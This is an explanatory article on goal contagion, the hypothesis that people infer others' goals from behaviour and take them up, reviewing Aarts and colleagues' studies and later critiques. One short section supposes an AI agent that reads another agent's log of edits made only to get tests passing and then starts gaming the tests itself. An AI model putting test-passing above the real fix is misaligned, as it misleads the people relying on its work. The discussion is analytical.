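# Goal Contagion: Taking Up Goals Inferred from Others' Behavior, in People and in Language Models

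## What goal contagion means

Goal contagion is the hypothesis in social psychology that people who see or read about someone's behavior infer that person's goal and then start pursuing it themselves, often without noticing.

The standard example comes from the experiment that introduced the idea. Dutch undergraduates had 30 seconds to read five sentences about Johan, a student who has finished his exams and will spend a month as an assistant on a farm in his village before leaving on a two-week car trip with friends. The sentences contain nothing about pay. The undergraduates then read on the screen that one short mouse-clicking task was left, and that they could do a final task to earn some money if enough time remained, so anyone who wanted the money had a reason to hurry. Undergraduates who were short of money hurried more after this story than after a control story in which Johan spends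 the month volunteering at a community center.

Aarts, Gollwitzer and Hassin concluded in *Goal Contagion* (2004) that these readers had caught a goal from Johan. They proposed two steps. In goal inference, the reader infers "he wants to earn money" from "he is going to work on a farm". In goal uptake, the reader starts to pursue earning money too. Psychologists mostly call this second step goal adoption, but "adoption" suggests a decision, and whether the reader decided anything is disputed. Later studies with larger samples have often found effects close to zero, so this remains a hypothesis.

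A reader can infer a goal without adopting it. *When your goals inspire my goals* (Corcoran, Brohmer and colleagues, 2020) points out that a reader with plenty of money may recognize Johan's goal but feel no desire to pursue it. Contagion requires both steps, so something must lead the reader from inferring the goal to adopting it. One possible explanation, which *Do behavioral observations make people catch the goal?* (Brohmer, Eckerstorfer and colleagues, 2021) attributes to the psychologist Kristin Laurin, is that the reader infers Johan's goal without noticing, finds it active in mind, and mistakes it for their own.

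Goal contagion could be useful. According to *Automatic goal inference and contagion* (2004), social animals often need to know and share each other's goals, but frequently don't announce their own, either because communication is limited or because they aren't aware of them. Picking up goals from behavior, without effort, would get around both problems.

Aarts and colleagues define a goal as a mental representation of a desired state, which can be something to do (work hard) or something to have (money). Papies and Aarts, in *Automatic self-regulation*, argue that a represented outcome becomes a goal only when a positive feeling goes with it. They describe an experiment in which people saw words about exertion, paired with positive words for some and neutral words for others, and then squeezed a handgrip on cue. The exertion words alone made people start squeezing sooner, but only the pairing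 with positive words made them squeeze harder. By this standard, a reader who merely has money in mind after the farm story has not yet taken up a goal.

### Four things that look similar

Johan's reader could end up working faster for several reasons that are not goal contagion.

One is mimicry, which means copying the observed action itself, whatever its goal. A student who mimicked Johan would go and look for farm work. To rule mimicry out, the experimenters chose a very different task, clicking on boxes. An earlier study shows why they needed to. The psychologist Andrew Meltzoff let 18-month-old toddlers watch an adult repeatedly try and fail to put a ring over a stick. Given the ring and stick, these toddlers completed the action as often as toddlers who had seen the adult succeed. They may have taken up the adult's goal, since they had never seen the finished act, but Aarts and colleagues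 judged that, with the same objects in the same setting, they might just have been using a movement they already knew.

In goal priming, an experimenter activates a goal by presenting a related word, picture or person. Suppose the student never reads about Johan and instead solves a word puzzle that contains "salary" and "wages". The student might then work faster for money, but without having inferred that goal from anyone's behavior. Bargh, Gollwitzer and Oettingen give the everyday example of a student with an exam coming up who walks past a picture of her father, her model for doing well in school, and without conscious thought gets out her notebook and starts work. The picture can have this effect even if it doesn't show her father doing anything.

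Goal contagion is hard to separate from priming. A farm story that ended with the words "to earn money" would name the goal and leave little to infer. In their meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies), Brohmer and colleagues therefore excluded experiments that mentioned the goal between the story and the measurement. That rule and several others, including one against behavior identical to the observed person's, removed 38 of the 96 effects they had coded, some of them from papers presented as work on goal contagion. The original experiment doesn't fully avoid this problem, because the message on the screen mentioned earning money. But both groups read the same message, so it alone cannot explain why one group was faster.

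Obeying a stated request is easier to distinguish from goal contagion. If the experimenter tells the student to work quickly to earn money, the goal is explicit and the student agrees to it. Wegner and Bargh, in a chapter for the *Handbook of Social Psychology*, treat this as a plain case of conscious control, so ordinary that researchers tend to overlook it. Even in experiments designed to reveal automatic behavior, participants listen to instructions and carry them out. Some experiments fall in between. Serena Chen, David Schechter and Shelly Chaiken had people spend 12 minutes imagining themselves as someone trying to get along with others, or as someone trying to be accurate. In a later discussion, those who had imagined trying to get along agreed more with their partner. The participants didn't connect the two tasks, which fits contagion. But the experimenters had asked them to take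 on the other person's perspective, and they did so for much longer than it takes to read five sentences.

Following a role model is the hardest case to separate from goal contagion. Suppose the student reads about Johan, thinks that a month of paid work is a sensible way to fund a vacation, and decides to earn some money too. The student makes the same inference and ends up with the same goal as in goal contagion, and may even click just as fast. But here the student adopts the goal deliberately and for reasons, so would drop it if the trip turned out to be free. The student can also report having made the decision. In *The effect of psychological distance on automatic goal contagion*, Wessler and Hansen (2017) make the same distinction between consciously deciding to pursue the goal behind someone's behavior and coming to pursue it without realizing.

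Brohmer, Fauler and colleagues (2019), in *Inspired to Lend a Hand?*, separate contagion from both mimicry and role modeling on the ground that the observer can pursue a similar goal by different behavior. This distinguishes contagion from mimicry, but the case for role modeling seems much weaker, since someone who admires Johan's thrift can decide to give math lessons instead of picking fruit. *Ripples in the pond*, a paper on cooperative role models, describes goal contagion as a theory in which observers infer a goal and "may decide to adopt" it. That wording removes the distinction between contagion and role modeling, and almost any case of learning from an example would count as contagion. The narrower definition, in which the observer takes up the goal without deciding to, is more useful. But behavior alone can't show that contagion in this sense has occurred, because a student who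 made a decision and a student who made none could behave identically.

### Where the idea came from

Theories of motivation had long held that a situation leads people to take up a goal only if they consciously decide to. Bargh (1999) still called this the dominant view, citing Albert Bandura, Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, and Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, among others. On this view, someone reading about Johan must choose to earn money before that goal can direct their behavior. Aarts and colleagues argue against this position, which they attribute to many of the same theorists and to earlier work by Gollwitzer, himself a coauthor of their paper.

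John Bargh proposed the alternative, the auto-motive model, in 1990. Gollwitzer and Bargh explain the reasoning in *Automaticity in Goal Pursuit*. Research in the 1970s and 1980s had shown that merely seeing something relevant can activate stereotypes, attitudes and ideas about character traits, if the person has often thought of them in its presence. Bargh assumed that goals are mental representations like any other, so the situations in which a person has regularly pursued a goal should activate it in the same way. Someone who has always competed with a brother should find the goal of competing active as soon as the brother walks in, without having chosen to compete. Bargh also assumed that a goal activated this way affects thought and behavior just as a consciously chosen one would. Gollwitzer and Bargh acknowledge that Bargh had derived the model from cognitive psychology, and that it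 needed experiments before anyone should believe it.

The model relies on links in memory between situations, goals and means. Repeatedly pursuing a goal in one kind of situation strengthens the link from that situation to the goal, and repeatedly using the same actions to pursue it strengthens the link from the goal to those actions. For a student who has done paid work every summer for years, the end of exams activates the goal of earning money, which activates the habit of checking job listings, and the student starts reading them without deciding to. Such links vary from person to person. Papies and Aarts describe research in which the thought of a destination brought cycling to mind only for people who habitually cycled to such places.

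Goal contagion uses only part of this structure. Johan's reader is sitting in a laboratory cubicle, which is not a place where the reader has regularly earned money, so there is no well-worn link from the situation to the goal. Goal inference has to do that job instead. Understanding why Johan is going to the farm activates the representation of earning money, and from there the reader's own links from goal to means take over. This would explain why the reader clicks faster and doesn't go looking for a farm. (The link can hardly be to clicking on boxes as such. It would have to be something more general, for instance that working quickly gets you to the paid part sooner.)

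If this is right, contagion mostly activates goals people already have rather than giving them new ones. Brohmer and colleagues (2019) draw this conclusion because the farm story affected only undergraduates who needed money.

### What "automatic" covers

Aarts, Gollwitzer and Hassin call goal contagion automatic, a word that covers several properties. Wegner and Bargh list four: the person does not intend the process, is not aware of it, needs little time or effort for it, and would find it hard to stop. Moors (2016), in *Automaticity*, defines the properties more carefully, separating speed from effort, and argues that they need not occur together. A skilled typist, for example, intends to write a word but gives the keys almost no attention. Moors recommends that anyone who calls a process automatic state which properties they mean.

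For Johan's reader, the properties come to this:

- Intention. For Moors, a process is intentional when a goal to engage in it causes it. The question is whether the reader set out to take up Johan's goal. Whether the reader meant to work fast is a separate matter, since someone could catch the goal unintentionally and then hurry on purpose.
- Awareness. Moors breaks this into awareness of the input, of the output, and of the passage from one to the other, and counts a process as unconscious if any of them is missing. The reader certainly knows about the story, and may know that they want the money. What they would typically miss is that the story has anything to do with it.
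- Control, in the sense of being able to stop. Could a reader who had heard about goal contagion prevent it? Bargh and Gollwitzer (2023), in *The Unconscious Sources of Motivation and Goals*, think that people can control even their unconscious motives once they learn of them.
- Effort. An effortless process should go on even when the reader's attention is elsewhere, say on keeping a long number in mind.

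These features don't always occur together, and effort is the most obvious example. Gollwitzer and Bargh describe unconscious motives as responding to the environment immediately and effortlessly. But Bargh and Gollwitzer also report that unconscious goals, once active, take up working memory and can distract people from what they are doing. Both can be true if it takes little effort to catch a goal but considerable effort to pursue it.

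Aarts and colleagues use "automatic" to mean without conscious intent or awareness. They checked for both by asking participants whether they had intended to work quickly and what they thought the study was about. Papies and Aarts use the word to mean only that people are unaware of what triggers and guides their behavior. So researchers who call goal contagion automatic usually aren't claiming that it is effortless or impossible to resist.

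### The same question for language models

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue the text it receives. Its context is all the text it processes before producing its next output. The context usually begins with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. The record of each step is added to its context.

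That context often includes the work of other agents, which can put a model in a situation like Johan's. Suppose an agent is told to repair a program, and its context contains a log of another agent's edits that make sense only as an attempt to get the automated tests to pass by any means. Nobody has told the repairing agent to put passing the tests above fixing the program. If its own edits start to do so, it may have taken up a goal it inferred from the log. It may instead have copied a pattern of edits, reacted to some word in the log, or treated the log as an instruction. This last possibility is harder to exclude for a model than for a student in a cubicle, because a model receives both its instructions and the examples of what others have done as text in one context.

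## How people infer a goal from behavior

Goal inference has stronger evidence behind it than the other step in goal contagion. People readily attribute goals, even to things that cannot have any. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed adults moving geometric shapes, and the adults explained the movements in terms of goals and other mental states. Aarts and colleagues note that people do this as long as the shapes move in a way that looks social. The habit is hard to suppress. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, cite work in which adults kept seeing minds in such shapes after the experimenters told them not to.

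Describing actions by their goals helps people predict what someone will do next and learn from that person's actions, according to *'Obsessed with goals'* (2007). For example, an observer who understands that Johan is going to a farm because he wants money can guess that he will look for work at a supermarket if the farm turns him away, and may remember farm work as a way to earn money. An observer who has noticed only that Johan is going to a farm has no idea what he will do if he is turned away.

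Infants seem to make such predictions within their first year. Baker and colleagues describe experiments in which György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and others showed moving shapes to infants between 6 and 12 months old. When the surroundings changed, the infants expected a shape to pursue the same goal by whatever route was now most efficient. They could also infer any one of the surroundings, the movement and the goal from the other two.

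In *Understanding the Intentions of Others* (Meltzoff, 1995), toddlers watched an adult try and fail to put a ring over a stick. Meltzoff ran control groups because a toddler given a ring and a stick might put one over the other anyway. The toddlers seem to have inferred the adult's goal, whether or not they took it up, because they needed some idea of what the adult was trying to do to pick a movement they had never seen completed.

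Toddlers also respond to the goals of things that look nothing like a person. In *Infants Help a Non-Human Agent*, Kenward and Gredebäck (2013) showed 17-month-olds a ball that seemed to be trying to reach something but was repeatedly blocked by a barrier. The toddlers lifted the ball over the barrier, and did so less often when the barrier didn't appear to block it. Kenward and Gredebäck consider two explanations, empathy and goal contagion, and both require that the toddlers first inferred where the ball was trying to go.

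### Which goal people infer

Most actions serve several goals at once, some of them means to others, so the same action can be described in several ways. Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner's action identification theory deals with how people choose among these descriptions. In an example from Wessler and Hansen, a person in a library may be "flipping pages", a low-level description of the movement, or "studying for an exam", a high-level description that includes the goal. Vallacher and Wegner found that when both descriptions are possible, people tend to settle on the higher-level one.

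A goal usually serves a still higher goal. Johan works on the farm to earn money, but presumably he wants the money for his vacation, and wants the vacation to spend time with friends. To check which goal readers would name, Aarts and colleagues gave 39 students one of the two Johan stories and asked, "What is the actor trying to do?" Of those who read the farm story, 90% wrote that he was trying to earn money, compared with 5.3% of those who read about volunteering.

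Corcoran and colleagues got a very different result in Austria when they tested stories modeled closely on the Dutch ones, in which a student planned to work in a supermarket before a vacation with friends. Only 36% of readers inferred that the student wanted to earn money. The figure rose to 83.8% when the researchers removed the vacation and the friends. The Dutch and Austrian pilot tests differed in more than country, so it's hard to say why the original wording worked so much better in the Netherlands. But if most readers infer that the student wants a nice vacation, failing to find contagion of the money goal is weak evidence against contagion.

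### Inferring a goal without meaning to

In all these pilot tests, the researchers asked readers about goals directly. Asking what Johan is trying to do makes readers think about his goals, so their answers can't show whether they would have inferred one unprompted. Hassin, Aarts and Ferguson (2005) therefore used indirect tests in four studies, reported in *Automatic goal inferences*.

The first two studies used surprise cued recall. Participants read sentences about people's behavior and later, without warning, had to recall them with the help of cue words. One sentence, quoted by Brohmer and colleagues (2019), was "The girl buys tools at the DIY shop", which implied the goal of manual labor. If readers infer that goal and store it with the sentence, a word for the goal should later help them recall the sentence. One study described behavior with a clear path to the goal, and the other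 described behavior with the path blocked. A weakness of cued recall, according to *Causal inference*, a review of research on language comprehension, is that readers might make the inference only at the memory test, when they see the cue and work backward to a sentence that would fit.

The third study used a probe recognition task, which avoids most of this problem. A word appears right after each sentence, and the participant judges whether the sentence contained it. When the word names the implied goal, the correct answer is no. *The Primacy-of-Warmth Effect on Spontaneous Trait Inferences* explains that, for character traits, someone who has already made the inference finds it harder to reject the word, and so answers more slowly or gets it wrong. This is good evidence that the inference is unintended, because it hurts performance on the task the participant is trying to do.

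In the fourth study, participants did a lexical decision task, in which they judged as fast as they could whether a string of letters was a word. People recognize a word sooner if something related is already active in their mind. According to Brohmer and colleagues' summary, sentences that implied a goal activated words related to it in both of these tasks. However, "tools" might call up "manual labor" by association alone, without any inference about what the girl wants. How strongly the result supports goal inference therefore depends on how closely the control sentences match the others in wording.

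### The Bayesian model

None of this explains how an observer gets from an action to one goal rather than another. Baker and colleagues treat the problem as planning in reverse. An observer knows roughly how someone with a given goal would act, and uses this knowledge to work back from the action to the goal. Bayes' rule gives the calculation:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The prior, P(goal), is how likely the observer thought the goal was before seeing the action. The likelihood, P(action | goal), is how probable the action would be if the person had that goal. The observer multiplies the two for each possible goal, then scales the results so that they add up to 1. Each scaled result is the probability of that goal given the action.

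Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader who hasn't yet heard about the farm thinks there is a 0.3 chance that Johan wants to earn money this month. A student who wants money would take the farm job with probability 0.6, and one who doesn't would take it with probability 0.05. The two products are 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. Dividing 0.18 by their sum, 0.215, gives about 0.84. After learning that Johan took the job, the reader is fairly sure that he wants money, mainly because a student who didn't would be unlikely to take it.

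The prior matters more when the action is weaker evidence of the goal. Suppose Johan volunteers instead, which he'd do with probability 0.05 if he wanted money and 0.1 if he didn't. A reader with a prior of 0.3 ends at about 0.18, and one with a prior of 0.5 ends at 0.33. For the farm job, the same change in the prior raises the result only from 0.84 to 0.92. Corcoran and colleagues found a similar pattern in their first experiment. Greedier readers of the volunteering story were more inclined to think the student wanted money, but greed made no detectable difference among readers of the supermarket story. Perhaps greedy people start with a higher prior that others want money. The analysis was exploratory, and Corcoran and colleagues don't interpret it in Bayesian terms.

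The full model derives the likelihood from a principle of rationality, which is that people expect others to pursue their goals efficiently. Baker and colleagues tested the model with animations of an agent moving through a simple maze toward one of several objects. Until the agent arrives, each straight step or pause carries the same penalty, and each diagonal step carries √2 times that penalty. An agent that wants to reach an object should therefore take a short route there. The model allows for some error, so a detour counts as evidence against a goal without ruling it out.

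In three experiments, people judged the agent's goal while it was moving, judged afterward what its goal had been at an earlier point, or predicted where it would go next. Baker and colleagues compared these judgments with several versions of the model with different priors. In some, the agent could change its goal on the way, and in others it could have subgoals. In their example, a woman who stops in the street, turns and runs back may have changed her mind about her destination, or she may have just mailed a letter and be going to her next errand. They concluded that people infer goals in an approximately rational way, at least in simple mazes, and are flexible about the kinds of goal they consider.

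These participants were giving considered judgments, so the results don't show that people make the same calculation when nobody asks them to judge. Baker and colleagues believe they do, and compare understanding actions to vision, which is effortless but depends on complicated processing. The philosopher Clarke disagrees in part, arguing in *Goal Ascription for the A-rational* that people identify some goals by fast processes that resemble perception and can't draw on the rest of what a person knows. This seems plausible for a ball heading toward an object, but less so for the farm story, because a reader can't infer from farm work that someone wants money without knowing that farms pay their workers.

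### The ball that tries the doors

If people infer goals in roughly this way, effort should make a goal easier to infer, because someone who goes to a lot of trouble for an outcome probably wants it. Giel Dik and Henk Aarts tested this in a 2007 experiment that also measured whether observers took up the goal.

Corcoran and colleagues used a film in which a small ball is trying to free a kite from a tree. A big ball comes in and approaches a square with four closed doors and a ladder inside. The big ball tries more of the doors before getting to the ladder in some versions than in others. All the versions show a ball in difficulty and another ball that could help, so they differ mostly in how hard the big ball tries.

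With invented numbers again, suppose a viewer gives a 0.3 chance that the big ball wants to help, and each attempt at a door is 2.5 times as likely if it does as if it doesn't. If the attempts are treated as independent, the probability that it wants to help rises to about 0.52 after one attempt and 0.94 after four. Helping is a more complicated goal than reaching an object because it depends on what the small ball wants, but the same approach can handle it. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extends the model to agents whose goal is to help or hinder another agent.

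After the film, Dik and Aarts measured how easily words related to helping came to mind, using a word completion task in one experiment and a reaction-time task in another. The more doors the ball had tried, the more easily these words came to mind. The smallest effect they reported was a modest correlation of 0.23. In a third experiment, viewers who had seen the ball try harder were more willing, when asked, to fill out an extra questionnaire without pay.

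Dik and Aarts also asked viewers directly whether the big ball had wanted to help. If viewers became helpful because they had inferred this goal, their answers should account for at least part of the film's effect on their willingness to help. But adjusting for the answers did not change the effect. Dik and Aarts concluded that a direct question may not capture the implicit inference that drives contagion. They could be right, but the answers may also have varied too little to account for the effect, if most viewers said yes whichever film they had seen. Or viewers may have become more helpful for some reason other than inferring the ball's goal.

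Brohmer and colleagues (2019) later measured explicit inference with video clips of people helping strangers, such as a woman who crosses the street to help someone with heavy grocery bags. In their second study, the clips raised viewers' scores for correctly naming the helping goal by about 1.4 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Explicit inference again did not predict helping, since viewers with higher scores were no more helpful afterward. However, the clips themselves had no effect on helping, so there was no effect for inference to explain.

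### Explicit, spontaneous and implicit measures

Corcoran and colleagues ran two experiments, Studies 1a and 1b, that compared three kinds of measures to find a good one for goal inference. For an explicit measure, the experimenter names a goal and asks how likely the observed person is to have it. For a spontaneous measure, the experimenter asks what the person is trying to achieve and checks whether the participant mentions the goal. For an implicit measure, the experimenter tests how readily words related to the goal come to mind, without asking about the person.

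In Study 1a, 160 students in Graz read about a student who was going to work in a supermarket or volunteer at a community center, with or without extra hours on evenings and weekends. In response to an open question, 83.8% of those who read about the supermarket said the student wanted to earn money, compared with 8.8% of those who read about volunteering. Participants then rated the likelihood of this goal on a scale from 1 to 9, and the researchers doubled the rating of anyone who had already mentioned money, so the maximum score was 18.

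On this combined score, readers of the supermarket story averaged 16.25 when the student worked long hours and 14.73 otherwise, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = .082). Effort had a clearer effect on readers of the volunteering story, whose average fell from 5.61 to 3.08 when the student put in extra time. This makes sense if people infer goals as Baker and colleagues suggest, because someone who gives up weekends for no pay is unlikely to be after money. But Study 1a gives only weak support to the idea that effort makes the money goal easier to infer. Study 1b, with more than twice as many participants, again found only a marginal effect of effort on readers of the supermarket story.

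Study 1b, run online with 380 participants in the final analysis, added an implicit measure similar to Dik and Aarts's. After reading the story, participants had 30 seconds to type as many one-syllable words beginning with G as they could. The target was "Geld", German for money, and participants scored higher the earlier they typed it. Someone who typed it second in a list of seven words would score 6/7.

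The story had a large effect on the spontaneous measure (d = 1.27, so the two groups' averages were 1.27 standard deviations apart) and a larger one on the explicit ratings. It had no detectable effect on word completion (d = 0.15, p = .16), and counting "Gold" and "Gier" (greed) as well didn't improve that measure. Hardly anyone typed "Geld", and Corcoran and colleagues suspect that the task leaves people too free to think of other words. The result may therefore reflect a poor test more than an absence of implicit inference, and the sample was too small to rule out a small effect.

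Other implicit tests have also given weak results. Wessler and Hansen ran two pilot studies in which students read about Anita, who either studies a lot or spends her time with friends. In both, the story made no significant difference to whether the students then sorted ambiguous words as "academic" or "social". The second pilot added a lexical decision task, which showed a small effect (p = .045). The effect was no longer significant without the 12 of 51 participants who suspected that the story was meant to influence them, though this may be because so few people remained.

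It is also unclear when to measure inference in a contagion experiment. Ideally, researchers would measure it after the story and before the behavior, since the inference is supposed to cause the behavior. But as Corcoran and colleagues point out, asking about Johan's goal at that point makes people think about it consciously, which could disrupt an automatic process. A lexical decision task is less obtrusive, but it shows words about money to everyone, including the control group, and could prime them all.

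Implicit measures have a more basic limitation that better tests wouldn't remove. Suppose a reader recognizes the word "money" faster after reading the farm story. The reader may have inferred that Johan wants money, or may now want money too. Or the story may only have brought money to mind, as a story about a bank would, without the reader thinking of it as anyone's goal. The word becomes more accessible in all three cases, so the reaction time can't show whose goal is active, or whether any goal is.

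Researchers have used the same kind of test to measure both goal inference and goal adoption. Corcoran and colleagues note that Dik and Aarts took the accessibility of helping words as a sign that participants had inferred a goal, while Jia and colleagues took accessibility as a sign that participants had adopted the goal themselves. Jia and colleagues also found that the accessibility of money words statistically accounted for the effect of a money story on behavior. This suggests that inferring a goal leads people to pursue it, unless the word test was measuring the readers' own desire for money. In that case, the finding shows only that people who want money will work for it.

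## When an inferred goal becomes the observer's own

A reader who recognizes the word "money" faster may only have money in mind. To find out whether readers had taken up the goal themselves, Aarts and colleagues measured what they did after the story. But a story about farm work might make readers act faster just by bringing hard work to mind, so the researchers looked for three properties that psychologists associate with goals. People pursue a goal harder the more they value the outcome, they act on it only when a suitable opportunity arises, and they stay ready to act on it for some time, whereas an idea that a story has merely brought to mind fades within minutes.

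Their 2004 paper reports six studies. Studies 1 to 3 each test for one of these properties, and Studies 4 to 6 cover a case in which readers infer a goal but don't take it up.

### Signs that readers had a goal

In Study 1, 83 undergraduates read one of the two Johan stories. The researchers had told them that the team could use the laboratory for only ten minutes and would stop the tasks when the time ran out. A 42-word message then announced the clicking task and the chance to earn money afterward if enough time remained. The researchers timed how long each student took to clear the message, as a measure of seeking the opportunity, and how long the clicking took, as a measure of effort. The paid task turned out to be a lottery in which students picked a number from 1 to 100 for a chance to win €20. About 20 minutes later, in what looked like another team's study, the students answered whether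 they had enough money for daily life. The researchers saved this question for the end because asking it at the start could have primed thoughts of money. Fifty-three students said no and 30 said yes.

Across all 83 students, readers of the farm story cleared the message in 9.15 seconds on average, against 10.88 for readers of the volunteering story. They finished clicking in 114.69 seconds against 121.31. Neither difference reached the usual threshold for significance (p = .09 and p = .08). The story made a clear difference only to students who were short of money:

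| Average time in seconds | Farm story | Volunteering story |
|---|---|---|
| Short of money: clearing the message | 8.12 | 11.18 |
| Short of money: clicking | 111.01 | 121.96 |
| Enough money: clearing the message | 10.67 | 10.23 |
| Enough money: clicking | 120.01 | 119.91 |

For students short of money, both differences are significant, and the difference in time to clear the message is large, at about one standard deviation. The faster group presumably read more quickly or skipped part of the text. It cleared the 42 words in 8.12 seconds, or about 310 words a minute, compared with 225 for students who took 11.18 seconds. The other three groups took roughly equal times, so the farm story seems to have sped up students who needed money, and there is little sign that the volunteering story slowed anyone down.

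The evidence that need matters is stronger for the message than for the clicking. For the clicking, the difference in the story's effect between the two kinds of student fell short of significance (p = .07). Also, the researchers couldn't randomly assign students to be short of money, so something that goes with it, such as years of summer jobs, might have made the difference instead.

Study 2 examined whether behavior fits the opportunity, using a different goal, casual sex. The 48 participants were all heterosexual men, because earlier research had found that men see this goal as desirable more readily than women do. They did a deliberately dull task with a computer mouse, then read about Bas, who runs into a former college friend, Natasha, in his favorite pub and tells her about his new job. In one version, he walks her home and asks, "May I come in?" In the control version, he watches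 people dance and thinks what a nice place it is. In a pilot test with 32 other men, 14 of the 16 who read the first version said that Bas wanted sex, compared with 3 of the 16 who read the control.

The researchers then used the computer to ask the men for feedback on the mouse task, which they attributed to an undergraduate named either Ellen or Edwin van Doorn. The researchers combined the length of the feedback and the time spent on it into one helpfulness score, measured in standard deviations from the average. They chose to measure helping because men seem to see it as a way to attract women. In a second pilot test, 52 men read about Rob, who is looking for casual sex and gives a woman feedback on a task she has designed. On a 9-point scale, they rated the chance that she would go out with him at 3.58 if he gave no help and 6.29 if he gave a moderate amount.

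The men who thought they were helping Ellen scored 0.67 after the story that implied sex and −0.37 after the control story. The scores for Edwin were −0.26 and 0.06, which did not differ significantly. So the story didn't make men more helpful in general. Mimicry can't explain the result either, since Bas gives nobody feedback. But each group had only about 12 men, and the scores for Ellen varied far more after the sex story than after the control story. A few men who wrote at length could account for much of the difference. Typing comments for a woman who isn't in the building is also an indirect way to pursue casual sex. Aarts and colleagues claim only that the goal activated a kind of behavior the men associated with it, not that the behavior would work.

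A simpler explanation for Study 2 is that a story about seeing a woman home might bring to mind the idea of being nice to women, which would benefit Ellen and not Edwin without anybody having a goal. Study 3 was meant to rule this out by checking whether the effect lasts. In a 1982 experiment, Timothy Wilson and John Capitman had found that men who read a boy-meets-girl story were friendlier to a woman immediately afterward, but not after four minutes of another task. Study 3 therefore had 65 men give feedback to a female undergraduate either right after the story or after five minutes of drawing figures.

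The men again gave more help after the sex story (p < .04), and the delay made no significant difference. Without the delay, the men scored 0.16 after the sex story and −0.14 after the control story. With it, they scored 0.31 and −0.38. The researchers had thought the effect might grow, because Bargh and others had reported in 2001 that a primed achievement goal got stronger over five minutes. The gap between the two stories more than doubled, but with about 16 men in each group, that could easily be chance.

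The part of Study 3 without the delay used nearly the same procedure as the half of Study 2 in which men helped Ellen, but the gap was 0.30, compared with 1.04 in Study 2. The researchers standardized the scores separately in each study, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a difference that large suggests that Study 2 overestimated the effect.

Participants in Studies 1 and 3 also rated their own intentions. In Study 1, students' ratings of how strongly they had meant to work fast were almost unrelated to how fast they had worked (correlations of .10 and .03). In Study 3, the men who had read the sex story did not report a stronger intention to help. Aarts and colleagues take this as evidence that the goal operated without awareness, though critics doubt that such checks can establish it.

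### When readers see the goal but don't take it up

Studies 4 to 6 are the paper's best evidence that readers don't take up every goal they infer, and so that uptake needs a separate explanation. Aarts and colleagues wrote a third version of the pub story in which Bas tells Natasha about the upcoming birth of his child, then walks her home and asks to come in. The last two sentences match those of the ordinary sex story. In a pilot test, men rated his purposes at 4.00 out of 10 for acceptability, compared with 7.65 when he had only talked about his job.

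In Study 4, 72 men each read one of the three stories, about 24 per story, and gave a woman feedback. Those who read the ordinary sex story scored 0.51 for helpfulness, compared with −0.24 for those who read the control story, which had no sex in it, and −0.26 for those who read the disapproved version, about the expectant father. The disapproved version had no more effect than the control story.

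The researchers used the same study to check two other explanations of their earlier results. People who imagine doing something become more likely to do it, so the men might have become more helpful by picturing themselves in Bas's place. But the three groups reported imagining this about equally. The men might also have been responding to how much they liked Bas. They liked him less as an expectant father (6.17 out of 10) than in the ordinary sex story (7.04), but adjusting for liking didn't change the results for helping.

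Study 5 supports the explanation that the disapproved version had no effect because it made casual sex itself less appealing. After reading one of the stories, 52 men had 1.5 seconds per item to say whether they wanted to do each of eight things. Six were fillers such as buying groceries, and the other two were making a pass at someone and making love to someone. The men said yes to these two 92% of the time after the ordinary sex story, 89% after the control story and 63% after the story about the expectant father.

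Aarts and colleagues also conclude from these figures that the ordinary sex story influenced helping in Study 4 only by bringing an already attractive goal to mind, since it did not make sex more desirable than the control story did. The data support this only weakly, because men in the control group already said yes 89% of the time, which left almost no room for an increase.

Study 6 dealt with another possibility. Perhaps the expectant father made readers think of several goals at once, such as getting even with his girlfriend or getting her attention, and these crowded out the goal of sex. The researchers asked 48 men to list up to five things that Bas was trying to do. They gave the sex goal a score of 1 if a man listed it first, less if it came further down, and 0 if it was missing. The average was .84 for the ordinary sex story and .80 for the disapproved one, and readers of the two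 listed about the same number of goals. (In the control group nobody mentioned sex.)

Readers therefore recognized the goal equally well in both versions, so disapproval must have affected uptake. Corcoran and colleagues suggest that disapproved behavior should make a goal easier to infer, because nobody breaks a social norm just to conform to it. Study 6 shows no sign of this effect, although the high scores would have made it hard to detect.

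One weakness of this argument is that it combines results from three groups of men. The men who helped less in Study 4 did not report how much they wanted sex, and those who reported this in Study 5 had no opportunity to help anyone. Showing that lower desire caused men to help less would require measuring both in the same people or, better, changing desire directly.

It is also unclear whether the men who read the disapproved version rejected the goal consciously. Aarts and colleagues first argue that the men couldn't have, because nobody can decide against something they don't know they are doing. But they concede that the circumstances might have drawn the men's attention to the goal. A man might think "that's a rotten thing to do", find the idea of casual sex less appealing for a few minutes, and never connect this with the feedback he types. He would then have evaluated the goal consciously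 without noticing that the evaluation affected his behavior.

All six studies had small groups. In Study 1, if the students were split evenly between the two stories, the groups had about 26 students each among those short of money and 15 each among the rest. The groups had about 12 men in Study 2, 16 in Study 3, 24 in Study 4, 17 in Study 5 and 16 in Study 6. With 12 people per group, a difference must be about 1.2 standard deviations for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and with 24 it must be about 0.8. Effects that large are rare in social psychology. Small studies that reach significance also tend to overestimate the effect.

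### Where the motivation comes from

Psychologists largely accept that once people have set a goal, they can pursue it skillfully without attending to what they are doing. Custers and Aarts start from this view in *The Unconscious Will*. Psychologists still disagree about how a goal could become someone's own without that person setting it, and there are several proposals for what this would require beyond inferring the goal.

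The simplest explanation for why an observer takes up an inferred goal is that the observer already values the outcome. Older theories of motivation held that people pursue an outcome if they want it and think they can reach it. A student who is short of money wants money before reading about Johan. The story brings the goal to mind and the message on the screen offers a way to reach it, so the student needs no new motivation. Corcoran and colleagues therefore place the observer's values at the second step, uptake.

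Brohmer and colleagues also predicted that, if contagion depends on value, goals that most people pursue should spread more easily than unusual ones, because any given observer is more likely to care about them. They didn't detect this difference, or any other moderator, in their meta-analysis.

Prior value fits Study 1 well, but it makes goal contagion look much like a reminder. It also conflicts with Julie Huang and John Bargh's proposal that an active goal steers people toward its outcome whether or not this suits their other goals and interests. If that held for goals people pick up from stories, students with enough money should also have hurried a little. They instead cleared the message slightly more slowly after the farm story, but with only about 15 students in each group, this is weak evidence.

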